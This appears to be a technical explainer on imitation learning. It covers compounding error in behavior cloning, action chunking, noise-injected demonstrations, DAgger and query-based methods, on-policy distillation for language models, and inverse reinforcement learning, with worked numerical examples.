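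Foster and colleagues keep the pessimistic premise about what follows a mistake but drop the premise that ε is independent of H. A clone that matches the same number of longer demonstrations has made more decisions correctly, so its error rate per step can be lower. Suppose again that H = 1,000 and the clone goes wrong in 1% of attempts. If it makes one wrong choice on the expert's states in each of those attempts, ε is 0.00001 and εH² gives the correct average loss, 10 points. If it is wrong at every step of those attempts, ε is 0.01 and εH² is 10,000 points, although the clone can still lose only 10 on average.

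Log loss matters because training is never perfect. The log losses of the steps add up to the log loss of the whole attempt, as they do for a written answer, so a small shortfall in training loosens the guarantee only slightly. With the 0-1 loss, an average error of ε per step can still worsen performance by as much as R × H × ε.

The policy must also use the same weights at every step (parameter sharing), as almost all neural policies do. If it instead chose separately from a million policies at each of 1,000 steps, ln|Π| would be 1,000 times as large. With one point per step, the loss would again grow with H². Rajaraman and colleagues' tables are policies of this kind, with separate parameters for each step.

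Experts whose actions are partly random are harder to copy. If every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H², where H is the number of steps, even for a policy that uses the same parameters at every step. Foster and colleagues show that the growth is linear in H when no single action, good or bad, changes the expected return by much.

They tested the main prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. The expert was a trained network in both cases. The clone had the same architecture, so that the policy class would contain the expert, but started with new random weights. Attempts lasted between 50 and 500 steps, with rewards rescaled so that the expert always averaged 1. For a given number of demonstrations, the clone's loss in Walker2d hardly changed as attempts got longer. In BeamRider it fell slightly, perhaps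 because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

The loss did grow when longer attempts required a more complex policy. A small language model that had to close brackets in the right order failed more often on longer sequences. The expert network's weights also grew with sequence length, a sign that the rule had become harder to represent.

In these experiments, the policy class could express the expert by design, but with real demonstrations it often cannot. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested cloning when the expert could see the full state but the learner could not. The clone's loss then depended strongly on H. Together with Foster and colleagues' results, this suggests that a policy class that cannot express the expert may be a more fundamental cause of compounding than a shortage of demonstrations. A person who demonstrates with a better view than the robot's camera creates the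 same problem.

### When a tiny error grows exponentially

Foster and colleagues' argument works only if the clone usually matches the expert exactly, which is impossible when commands are continuous, such as distances. By their count, a clone that commands distances departs from the expert in every attempt and may fail completely. In reality, an error of 0.1 mm is harmless unless it grows.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that copying errors can grow exponentially even under conditions that look safe. They study stable systems, in which the effects of a disturbance shrink exponentially. For example, if a 1 mm displacement shrinks by 10% at each step, only 0.35 mm remains after ten steps. Their systems are stable both when left alone and when the expert controls them, and the expert's rule is smooth and deterministic.

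A simple policy reacts smoothly to the current state alone and has the same noise, if any, in every state. For any learner that returns such a policy, there is a task in which the error in use is at least on the order of 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a cap. This factor is about 130 at H = 100 and about 17,000 at H = 200. The proof covers every method of learning such a policy from demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice.

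The proof rests on two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. In one numerical case of their construction, x is the robot's sideways error, y is another part of its state, and u and v are commands:

| | Next x | Next y | Expert's command u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | −1.4x − 0.6y |
| Machine B | −0.9x + 0.6y + u | 0.2y + v | 0.9x − 0.6y |

Both machines settle if u and v are zero. On machine A, a positive x would grow by itself, but it also makes y negative, which pushes x back. The experts cancel the effect of y on x and correct x directly. All the demonstrations start with x = 0, and the experts keep it there, so recordings from the two machines look identical. They show only that u = −0.6y when x is zero.

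A clone that copies this still needs a value for a, its response to sideways errors, in u = ax − 0.6y. The next x will then be (1.4 + a)x on machine A and (−0.9 + a)x on machine B. For the error to shrink, a must lie between −2.4 and −0.4 on machine A, but between −0.1 and 1.9 on machine B, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, multiplies the size of the error by 1.15 per step on either machine, and after 50 steps the error is more than 1,000 times as large. The clone has cancelled the effect that kept machine A stable without learning the correction the expert used instead.

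The first small error comes from another region of the task, where the expert's rule is curved and the clone can only approximate it. Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on such a system. A clone trained with squared error made larger errors in use even as its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Over long attempts, random commands beat every learned policy they compared, because the system was stable on its own.

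They prove a harsher result for systems that can be unstable when left alone. With enough dimensions, error can grow like 2^H, and no policy or algorithm prevents it if the learner has only ordinary demonstrations.

### Why the results are compatible

| Result | Commands | What the learner is like | Effect of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Discrete | Errs at a fixed rate ε per step | Loss up to εH² |
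| Rajaraman and colleagues | Discrete | Has a separate table entry for each state and step | Loss of order \|S\|H²/n in the worst case |
| Foster and colleagues | Expert can be matched exactly | Has shared parameters and a class that contains the expert | None beyond R and Π |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous | Is smooth and simple | Error can grow like 1.05^H, up to a cap |

Foster and colleagues make complete departures from the expert rare, so they can assume that each one is a disaster. With continuous commands, small departures happen all the time, and the outcome depends on how the machine and the policy respond to them. A guarantee for one case therefore does not apply to the other.

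Both sides' proofs are also about worst cases. Walker2d has continuous commands, yet Foster and colleagues' clones did no worse in longer attempts. This shows that a real controller need not resemble machines A and B, though it does not refute the exponential result.

Some vision-language-action models round continuous commands to a fixed list of values, which falls between the two cases. The clone can match the rounded command exactly, but the rounding adds a small error that may grow. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with H, for instance as H or H², if the system is stable and the policy's probabilities change smoothly from state to state.

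### Policies that avoid the trap

The exponential result for stable systems assumes a simple policy, and Simchowitz and colleagues show how more complex policies can avoid it. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, the next error is either 1.5x + u or −1.5x + u, where x is the current error and u is the policy's command, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy that alternates between u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x brings the error to zero within two steps in either case, although the error triples first if the policy starts with the wrong command. Choosing between the two commands at random at each step leaves an error after ten steps in only one attempt in 1,024 on average.

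Engineers wouldn't build a robot policy this way, but diffusion policies can also vary their randomness from state to state. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, errors grew less with a diffusion policy than with squared-error cloning, even though the expert had only one way to do the task.

Action chunking helped more. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential error growth if the machine is stable when left alone. The robot does not react to its own errors while it carries out a chunk, so they have time to fade. In a simplified case, each new decision triples the error and the machine shrinks it by 20% per step. Deciding at every step then multiplies the error by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 each time. With chunks of ten actions, the factor is 3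 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.32 per chunk, so the error shrinks toward zero. Five actions would be just enough, and the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which each decision multiplies the error.

To benefit fully from predicting a long chunk of actions, a robot has to execute more than the first one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool, with a deterministic expert and full knowledge of the state. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting further ahead had a smaller effect. The system was stable because a fast low-level controller moved the arm to the target positions it received. Chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that has no such controller.

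Later work disputes how much of chunking's success this explains. An older explanation is that chunking reduces the number of decisions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tested that idea with delayed policies, which decide at every step but use an old observation. These policies performed about as well as chunked ones, so fewer decisions cannot be the whole reason. The paper also proves that chunking does not remove exponential error growth in general. With chunks of k actions, worst-case error still grows at least as fast as (k + 1)^(H/k), or about 1.27^H for k = 10. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee is stronger because it assumes a stable machine.

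*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines what determines the best number of actions to execute before taking a new observation. With only 100 demonstrations, compounding error mattered enough that the policy did best when it executed four actions at a time, even when the expert's actions depended only on the current state. With more data, compounding error mattered less, and the best number depended more on whether the expert's actions reflected the past, as they do when a person pauses.

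### Demonstrations with deliberate disturbances

The other solution is to change the data. A single demonstration with a small sideways error would distinguish machine A from machine B, because the expert would respond with −1.4x on one and 0.9x on the other. This is why spread-out demonstrations make cloning more reliable. Simchowitz and colleagues' guarantee against exponential error growth holds even when the machine is unstable without control, provided the expert can stabilise it and both the expert and the clone are smooth.

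Experts tend to avoid such errors, so Zhang and colleagues create them by adding random noise to the expert's commands. If the expert commands 10 cm, the robot might move 10.5 cm. The dataset stores 10 cm for the original state, then records how the expert corrects the extra half-centimetre. Random noise is useful because it produces the largest deviations in the directions that the system amplifies most, where a clone's errors would also grow fastest. For smooth systems that the expert can stabilise, Zhang and colleagues prove that the clone's squared error in use is at most proportional to H times its training error.

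When noise is added to the expert's commands, the dataset must record the command the expert intended, because copying the noisy command teaches the disturbance along with the correction. On HalfCheetah, training on noisy commands was catastrophic at a noise level where training on the intended ones improved performance. Some demonstrations should also be free of noise. Otherwise, the clone gets too little data from the path it is meant to follow, and can retain an error no matter how many noisy demonstrations it gets.

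With enough noise, the HalfCheetah clone performed about as well as policies trained with DAgger, although Zhang and colleagues collected all the data in advance, without using the clone's own attempts. But their experts were trained networks, which respond to a disturbance immediately and consistently. A person controlling a robot arm that keeps jerking may not respond as quickly or consistently, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may be undesirable in highly dexterous tasks. Noise also causes only small deviations from the expert's path, so a clone that makes a larger mistake, such as leaving the mug on the table and carrying an empty gripper to the shelf, can still reach states that no disturbed demonstration contains.

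## Expert labels on the learner's own states

Engineers can also let the learner make its own mistakes and ask the expert what to do about them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
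2. The learner attempts the task, and a computer records every state it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. The computer adds the states and answers to all the earlier data, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

A policy trained on the answer "go back for the mug" might go back but approach the handle from the wrong side. If so, the expert provides answers for that mistake in the next round. The old data stay in the training set so that learning one correction doesn't undo another.

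The expert can also keep some control during the attempts. At each step, the robot executes the expert's action with probability β. The simplest version sets β to 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. Lowering β more slowly can keep a poor early policy from spending whole attempts stuck in one place, but the average β must approach zero for the guarantee to hold, because the learner will eventually have to act alone.

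### The no-regret argument

In each round, the learner picks a policy and then receives a loss, which is how often that policy disagrees with the expert in the states the policy itself reached. Regret is the learner's average loss over all rounds, minus the average loss of the single policy that would have done best on the same states. A method is no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. Ross and colleagues rely on a known result that retraining on all the data so far is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss can be strongly convex for linear policies but generally isn't for neural networks.

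Suppose that four rounds produce policies that disagree with the expert in 30%, 12%, 6% and 4% of the states they reach, or 13% on average. If the best single policy would have disagreed in 3% of all those states, the regret is the difference, 10 percentage points. If the regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds and the 3% stays the same, then after 40 rounds the regret is 1 point and the average disagreement is 4%. At least one of the 40 policies must be at or below that average, so the engineer can find a policy that disagrees with the expert in at most 4% of the states it reaches.

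Each mistake loses at most μ points, where μ is the recoverability, so a policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of its own states loses at most μHε points per attempt on average. With H = 1,000, μ = 2 and ε = 4%, that is 80 points out of 1,000. Foster and colleagues show that if the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite policy class Π, DAgger loses at most on the order of μH log|Π|/n points after n attempts in which the expert labels every state.

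The no-regret argument compares the learner only with the best policy for the states it visited. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) prove in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* that this can lead to a bad policy even with unlimited data. In their example, a learner faces three forks in a row and can only go left every time, which is best, or right every time. If it goes right at the first fork, the expert's answers along that path are "left, right, right", because after that first turn the best route is to the right. Two of the three answers favour "always right", and each further attempt adds the same three answers, so the learner keeps going right and has no regret. This failure requires unlucky initial demonstrations, and a policy that could choose differently at each fork would avoid it.

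### Karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on two video games, using linear policies that acted five times a second. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person supplied the steering labels for a track that floats in space. A policy trained only on the person's demonstrations did not get better at staying on the track with more of them, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's policy never fell off.

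In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned policy had no examples of what to do when it was right next to one and often got stuck there. The policy trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck. It covered an average distance of about 2,980 in stages roughly 4,250 long, and 3,030 when the expert kept some control in the early rounds.

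Such simple policies almost certainly could not have copied either expert exactly. The games therefore don't show whether querying helps a learner that can.

### Counted per attempt, queries don't help in general

Foster and colleagues show that much of DAgger's theoretical advantage disappears if behavior cloning uses log loss. The table gives the guarantees without their constant factors, for a million candidate policies, 10,000 attempts, H = R = 1,000 and μ = 2.

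| Method | Loss at most on the order of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning with 0-1 loss | RH log\|Π\|/n | 1,380 points, more than the 1,000 available |
| DAgger | μH log\|Π\|/n | 2.8 points |
| Cloning with log loss | R log\|Π\|/n | 1.4 points |

When every step can earn one point, DAgger's guarantee beats that of log-loss cloning only if μ is below 1. Foster and colleagues also prove that no better way of querying the expert would change this in general. For any number of attempts n, there is a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses at least on the order of H/n points, even though a single wrong action lowers the score by at most one point.

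A rare starting state can have this effect. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 starts in an unusual state and stays there for all H steps, and the learner knows everything except the right action in that state. After 1,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance that the state has never come up. Asking the expert questions during those attempts would not have helped, because nobody could have reached the state on purpose.

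Queries do help when a policy has separate parameters for each step, which is rare, because DAgger's guarantee then contains μ where cloning's contains R. Foster and colleagues caution that their result may not account for practical complications, such as a policy class that doesn't contain the expert.

### Counted per label, they can

When the unusual state comes up, an expert who labels the whole attempt answers the same question H times, though one answer would be enough. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore count only the states the expert labels, not the learner's attempts. Their method, STAGGER, lets the learner complete an attempt, picks one of its states at random, asks the expert to label only that state, and updates the policy before the next attempt. After N labels, the loss is at most about μH log|Π|/N.

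To compare this with cloning, suppose that a queried label costs C times as much as one state-action pair from a demonstration. The budget for N answers would then buy CN pairs, or CN/H demonstrations. Replacing n with CN/H in the guarantee for log-loss cloning gives a loss of about RH log|Π|/(CN). Queries have the better guarantee if

μH log|Π|/N < RH log|Π|/(CN), which simplifies to C < R/μ

With R = 1,000 and μ = 10, queries give the better guarantee as long as a queried label costs less than 100 times as much as an offline one. For example, with H = 1,000 and a million candidate policies, 20,000 queried labels limit the loss to about 7 points. If queried and offline labels cost the same (C = 1), that budget pays for 20 demonstrations, which limit the loss to about 690 points. If a queried label costs 100 times as much (C = 100), the budget pays for 2,000 demonstrations, and the two guarantees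 are equal.

A factor of 100 is smaller than it sounds, because a demonstration produces labels very quickly. At 50 commands a second, each pair takes a fiftieth of a second of the person's time, so a two-second answer takes 100 times as long. If the robot made only one decision a second, the same answer would take twice as long as a pair.

The break-even ratio also compares worst-case guarantees, and Li and Zhang's experiments suggest a smaller advantage in practice. They tested four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using trained networks as experts and attempts of 1,000 steps. STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, but gained less on the two easier ones. For one robot, a two-legged walker, they suggest that queries are still worthwhile at C = 3. These robots take continuous commands, which the theory does not cover.

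Querying the expert from the start has another drawback, because an untrained learner reaches few useful states. Li and Zhang's combined method, WARM-STAGGER, first rules out every candidate policy that contradicts the available demonstrations, then queries the expert as before. Its guarantee is not much worse than the better of the guarantees for learning from demonstrations alone and from queries alone.

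In one task they constructed, combining demonstrations with queries to the expert works far better than using either alone. The expert walks along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal, and occasionally slips onto a safe slope. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area, where a learner that doesn't know the way out stays until the attempt ends. The expert never enters the rest area, so demonstrations don't show the way out. A learner that relies on queries alone keeps falling off the cliff. With enough demonstrations of the edge, a learner that can also query the expert survives long enough to reach the rest area and ask for the way out.

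On the MuJoCo robots, WARM-STAGGER performed about as well as querying alone when both kinds of label cost the same. At C = 2, it did better than either querying alone or demonstrations alone, provided a suitable share of the budget went to demonstrations.

### Learners that cannot copy the expert

The guarantees above assume that the policy class contains the expert. Laskey and colleagues had already found in 2016 that this assumption matters when comparing DAgger with cloning. In 100 randomly generated grid mazes, DAgger clearly beat cloning when the learner was a linear model too simple to represent the expert, although neither method reached the expert's score. When the learner was a deep decision tree, both methods reached the expert's score equally fast.

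Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that querying the expert can make the learner's job simpler. For example, an expert may choose arbitrarily between two equally good routes. The learner can earn the same reward by knowing only that both are good, without representing each choice as it would have to do to copy the expert. Their method, OVI, therefore learns a value function, which estimates the reward still to come after each action. OVI queries the expert about states the learner reaches, finds the candidate value function that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's, and makes high-value actions more likely.

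In four simple control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 neurons in each of two layers, and the learners had between 2 and 64 per layer. Cloning and DAgger both did well at 64 but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI still performed well with 2. Viano and colleagues also prove that demonstrations alone cannot provide this benefit in general, even if the learner can represent the expert's value function. Queries can therefore help a small learner, but DAgger misses part of this benefit because it trains the learner to match the expert's exact actions.

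### Why people label badly

These results also assume that the expert's answers are correct. That is reasonable when the expert is a trained network, but Laskey and colleagues found that people struggle to say what they would have done. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one block at least 10 cm away from its neighbours. In one condition, each student gave 60 demonstrations with a game controller. In the other, they gave 20 demonstrations, then watched half-speed videos of 40 attempts by the robot and used a mouse to indicate the right movement at each moment. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in about 60% of attempts, compared with 40% for those trained partly on the video labels.

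Part of the gap may come from the states the robot reached, because its mistakes required awkward recoveries, such as backing up, that the demonstrations rarely needed. A second test removed this difference by having five of the students operate the robot and then try to give the same commands again through the labelling screen. They could not reliably reproduce their own actions, even in situations they had just handled. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out.

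A likely reason is that labellers get no feedback. A person in control can push a block, see how far it slides and push again, whereas a labeller has to predict the result. Half-speed video gives the labeller more time but still no feedback.

Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, note that when the expert shares control during the attempt, constant switching between the expert's and the policy's actions can make the machine oscillate and hard to steer. HG-DAgger, a later variant of DAgger, lets the expert take over for a whole stretch instead.

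### Noise as a substitute for queries

Adding noise to the expert's commands also produces examples of recovery, but keeps the person in control. The right amount of noise is hard to choose. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) sets it from the learner's errors. The researchers collect some demonstrations, train a policy, and compare its commands with the person's on the recorded states. If the policy is typically wrong by 2 cm sideways and 0.5 cm forwards, the noise in the next demonstrations is four times as large sideways as forwards. They can then scale up the noise, because the policy will drift further when it acts alone.

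DART performed as well as DAgger on four simulated robots, with a trained network as the expert. During training on a simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less than the expert. On a real robot, policies that poor could cause repeated falls.

Four people then taught a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. With 40 demonstrations per person for each method, policies trained with DART succeeded in 79% of attempts, and those trained with ordinary behavior cloning succeeded in 49%. Doubling the variance of the noise reduced DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because the robot became too hard to control. The experiment did not include DAgger, so it doesn't show whether DART or DAgger works better with human teachers.

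Researchers disagree about whether the noise needs such careful shaping. Equal noise in every direction did badly in the DART experiments, but Zhang and colleagues found it reliable on a simulated humanoid, where both DART and DAgger could fall behind. The DART team had fixed its equal noise at a single level, which may explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeatedly querying the expert is unnecessary in continuous control if the expert can stabilise the machine.

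Wang and Kantor add noise to the recorded states afterwards, rather than shaking the robot, and compute a smooth path back to what the expert did. In a simulated reaching task with a planning program as the expert, this raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points over the same data without noise. The best amount of noise fell as the policy improved, so a level chosen at the start would have become too high.

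### A teacher model as the expert

Programs can answer thousands of questions consistently, which removes much of the difficulty people have with labelling. *On-policy distillation* applies the idea to language models. The student, usually a smaller model, writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model scores each fragment of it. A student that trains on the teacher's text learns to continue that text, but in use it must continue its own. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) traces this motivation to Ross and colleagues' work.

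The teacher scores each fragment given everything the student has written so far, including its mistakes. The training signal is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. Suppose the student gives "1932" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05. The signal is ln 0.05 − ln 0.5 ≈ −2.3, so training makes "1932" less likely. If the student gives the next fragment 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is about +0.7, so training makes that fragment more likely. Averaged over the student's possible choices, the signal equals the negative of the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the two models differ.

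Unlike DAgger, the method trains the student on newly written text instead of a growing collection, and in the simplest version the teacher scores the student's choice without providing a better one. Some versions provide more information by scoring several candidates. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) has the student continue passages from ordinary training text and compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for 16 possible fragments at each position.

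The reverse divergence also suits a student that cannot copy everything the teacher does. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) explains that this divergence leads the student to concentrate on whichever of the teacher's preferred answers it can represent. The paper also reports that the method has reached production, with the developers of KAT-Coder-V2 using it to combine five specialised coding models into one.

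Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* that the simplest version barely corrects fragments the student is confident about. Because of how language models compute probabilities, a training step changes a fragment's internal score in proportion to the signal times 1 − p, where p is the student's probability. If the teacher's probability for a fragment is half the student's, the signal is −0.69 whatever p is. The product is about −0.35 at p = 0.5 but only −0.007 at p = 0.99, so a confident mistake gets a fiftieth of the correction. To fix this, they match the two models' probabilities for the fragment directly.

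The teacher's score measures how likely the teacher would be to write a fragment, not whether the answer is correct. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system for training language models that therefore lets engineers combine the score with a separate reward for doing the task.

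## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring the goal behind the behaviour

Behavioural cloning and DAgger train a policy to choose the expert's actions without working out what the actions were for. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from the expert's behaviour which reward the expert could have been pursuing. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which is given a reward and finds a policy that earns a lot of it.

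Control engineers had a version of the problem early on. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace it to 1964, when Kalman solved a simple case under the name of inverse optimal control. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the form used in machine learning: given optimal behaviour, and knowledge of how the world responds to actions, find a reward for which that behaviour is optimal. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives their test for a candidate reward. In every state s, the expert's action a* must do at least as well as every other action a:

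Σ P(s′|s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

Here P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads to the next state s′, and V(s′) is the expected return from there if the expert keeps acting.

Suppose an expert can carry a mug to the shelf, which breaks it one time in ten, or leave it on the table. Let a shelved mug be worth 1, a mug on the table 0, and a broken mug −p. Carrying is then worth 0.9 − 0.1p on average, so if the expert carries the mug, p can be at most 9. Any smaller value also fits the behaviour, as does a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore favour rewards under which the expert's behaviour scores much higher than the alternatives. They also add a penalty term that, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states.

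A robot that has learned a reward can optimise it again when circumstances change. If somebody raises the shelf by 40 cm, a clone may still carry the mug to the old height, whereas a robot with a reward for "mug upright on the shelf" can work out a new movement. The reward can also be reused on a different body. Gao and colleagues point out that one arm may be unable to reach a position that another reaches easily, so copied commands can be useless even though the goal has not changed. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". However, a reward does not specify how to act, so the robot needs a further round of planning or practice to find a policy.

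### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng observed that they could drive competently but could not write down a reward for driving well. They could, however, list what such a reward might depend on, such as the lane and the distance to the nearest car. These quantities are features, φ(s), and the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. A policy's expected return is then

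J(π) = E[Σₜ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

where μ(π) contains the feature counts, the average total of each feature over an attempt. (The paper also gives later steps less weight, which does not affect the argument.) Two policies with the same feature counts must have the same return, whatever the weights are.

Approximate matches also work. Suppose that in 600 steps of driving, the expert spends 420 in the right lane and 180 in the middle, while the learner spends 414 and 186. Their returns differ by 6 × (w_middle − w_right). If the absolute values of all the weights sum to at most 1, this difference is at most 6 points, whichever lane the expert preferred.

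To find a policy with the right counts, the algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and optimising it:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature counts.
2. Find the weights for which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

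The result is a collection of policies. An engineer can pick one after watching them, or a computer can choose one at random before each attempt, with probabilities that make the average counts match the expert's. Suppose a commuter takes route A on 80% of days and route B on 20%. The algorithm finds one policy that always takes A and another that always takes B, then picks the first with 80% probability each day.

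Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 × 128 squares, where a few regions carried hidden rewards and 30% of moves failed. The method approached the expert's score after only a few demonstrations. A simple form of cloning, which repeated the expert's action in squares covered by the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations.

They then drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The program had 15 features and ran for 30 rounds, after which the researchers chose a policy by inspection. These are some of the results:

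| Driving style | Time in collision, driver | Time in collision, learner | Inferred weight for collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

Judging by eye, the learner reproduced every driving style, and most of the inferred reward weights made sense. But for the driver who ignored other cars, the method inferred a slightly positive weight for hitting them. This can happen because the method guarantees a return close to the expert's but doesn't guarantee the correct weights.

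The guarantee's data requirement is also very conservative. With 15 features, the method needs about 19,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that its return differs from the expert's by at most 10% of the maximum possible return. The experiment used one demonstration per style. The method also needs a good list of features, a model or simulator of the environment, and a reinforcement learning program that it can run in every round.

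### Maximum entropy and the two routes

Ng and Russell's definition doesn't fully explain the commuter's choices. Someone who sometimes takes A and sometimes B can be optimal only if the two routes are equally good, but that doesn't explain why they take A four times as often. Feature matching reproduces the split, but Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many different mixtures of policies can produce the same feature counts, and that feature matching provides no rule for choosing between them.

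They choose the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one that still matches the expert's feature counts. It favours one trajectory over another only as far as the counts require. When actions have predictable results, this distribution has a simple form:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Better trajectories are more likely, but the expert can still take a worse one. For the commuter,

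0.8 / 0.2 = exp(R_A) / exp(R_B) = exp(R_A − R_B)

so R_A − R_B = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Adding 10 to both rewards would change nothing, so the data determine only the difference.

Describing routes by their features lets the result apply to other routes. If A is five minutes faster than B and the routes are otherwise alike, each minute saved adds 1.39/5 ≈ 0.28 to the reward. For two new routes that differ by ten minutes, the difference in reward is 2.77, and the model predicts that the commuter will take the faster one 16 times out of 17. A policy cloned from the choices between A and B would give no prediction for roads the commuter had never used.

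With more than a few routes, a computer finds the weights by repeated small adjustments. The gradient, the direction that makes the demonstrations more likely, is the expert's feature counts minus the counts the model predicts with its current weights. Suppose the only feature is 1 for route A and 0 for route B, and the expert takes A 80% of the time. With a starting weight of 0, the model predicts A half the time, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Adding 0.3 to the weight raises the prediction to 57% and reduces the gradient to 0.23. The adjustments shrink as the weight approaches 1.39, where the model predicts A 80% of the time. Because the feature counts now match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the return also applies.

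The model's own counts take the most computation, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every trajectory by working backwards from the destination. Suppose that three equally good routes lead from home to work, and that two of them share a road as far as a second junction. If each has a reward of 0, it contributes exp(0) = 1 to Z, so Z is 2 at the second junction and 2 + 1 = 3 at home. The driver therefore takes the shared road with probability 2/3, and each complete route has probability 1/3. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute how often the driver visits each road. Some earlier methods compared only the best outcome of each turn, so they would give the shared road a probability of 1/2 and its two routes 1/4 each, although all three routes are equally good.

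If actions have random results, Ziebart and colleagues' formula is only an approximation. A later version, maximum causal entropy, counts the randomness in the expert's choices but not in the world's response to them. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of the problem.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

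Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The map contained over 300,000 road segments, and the reward depended on 22 features, including the type of road, its speed and the number of left turns. The researchers learned the feature weights from about 1,850 trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points.

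| Method | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn model, using its learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did best, and the differences were statistically significant. But it beat the turn-by-turn model, which also infers a reward, by only about one percentage point on the first measure. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route baseline came from learning drivers' preferences at all, rather than from using maximum entropy to learn them. The learned reward included a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which discouraged routes with many short segments.

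Road networks suit this method unusually well because the map supplies the model of the environment and each turn reliably leads to the expected road. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) later applied inverse reinforcement learning to routes in a commercial map service.

### A classifier in place of a list of features

A robot arm has no map, and nobody can easily list the features of a good grasp. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) removed the need for a map or a feature list. They proved that if the reward can be any function, inferring it with maximum causal entropy and then optimising it produces a policy that visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does. An engineer who only wants the policy can therefore try to match those frequencies directly.

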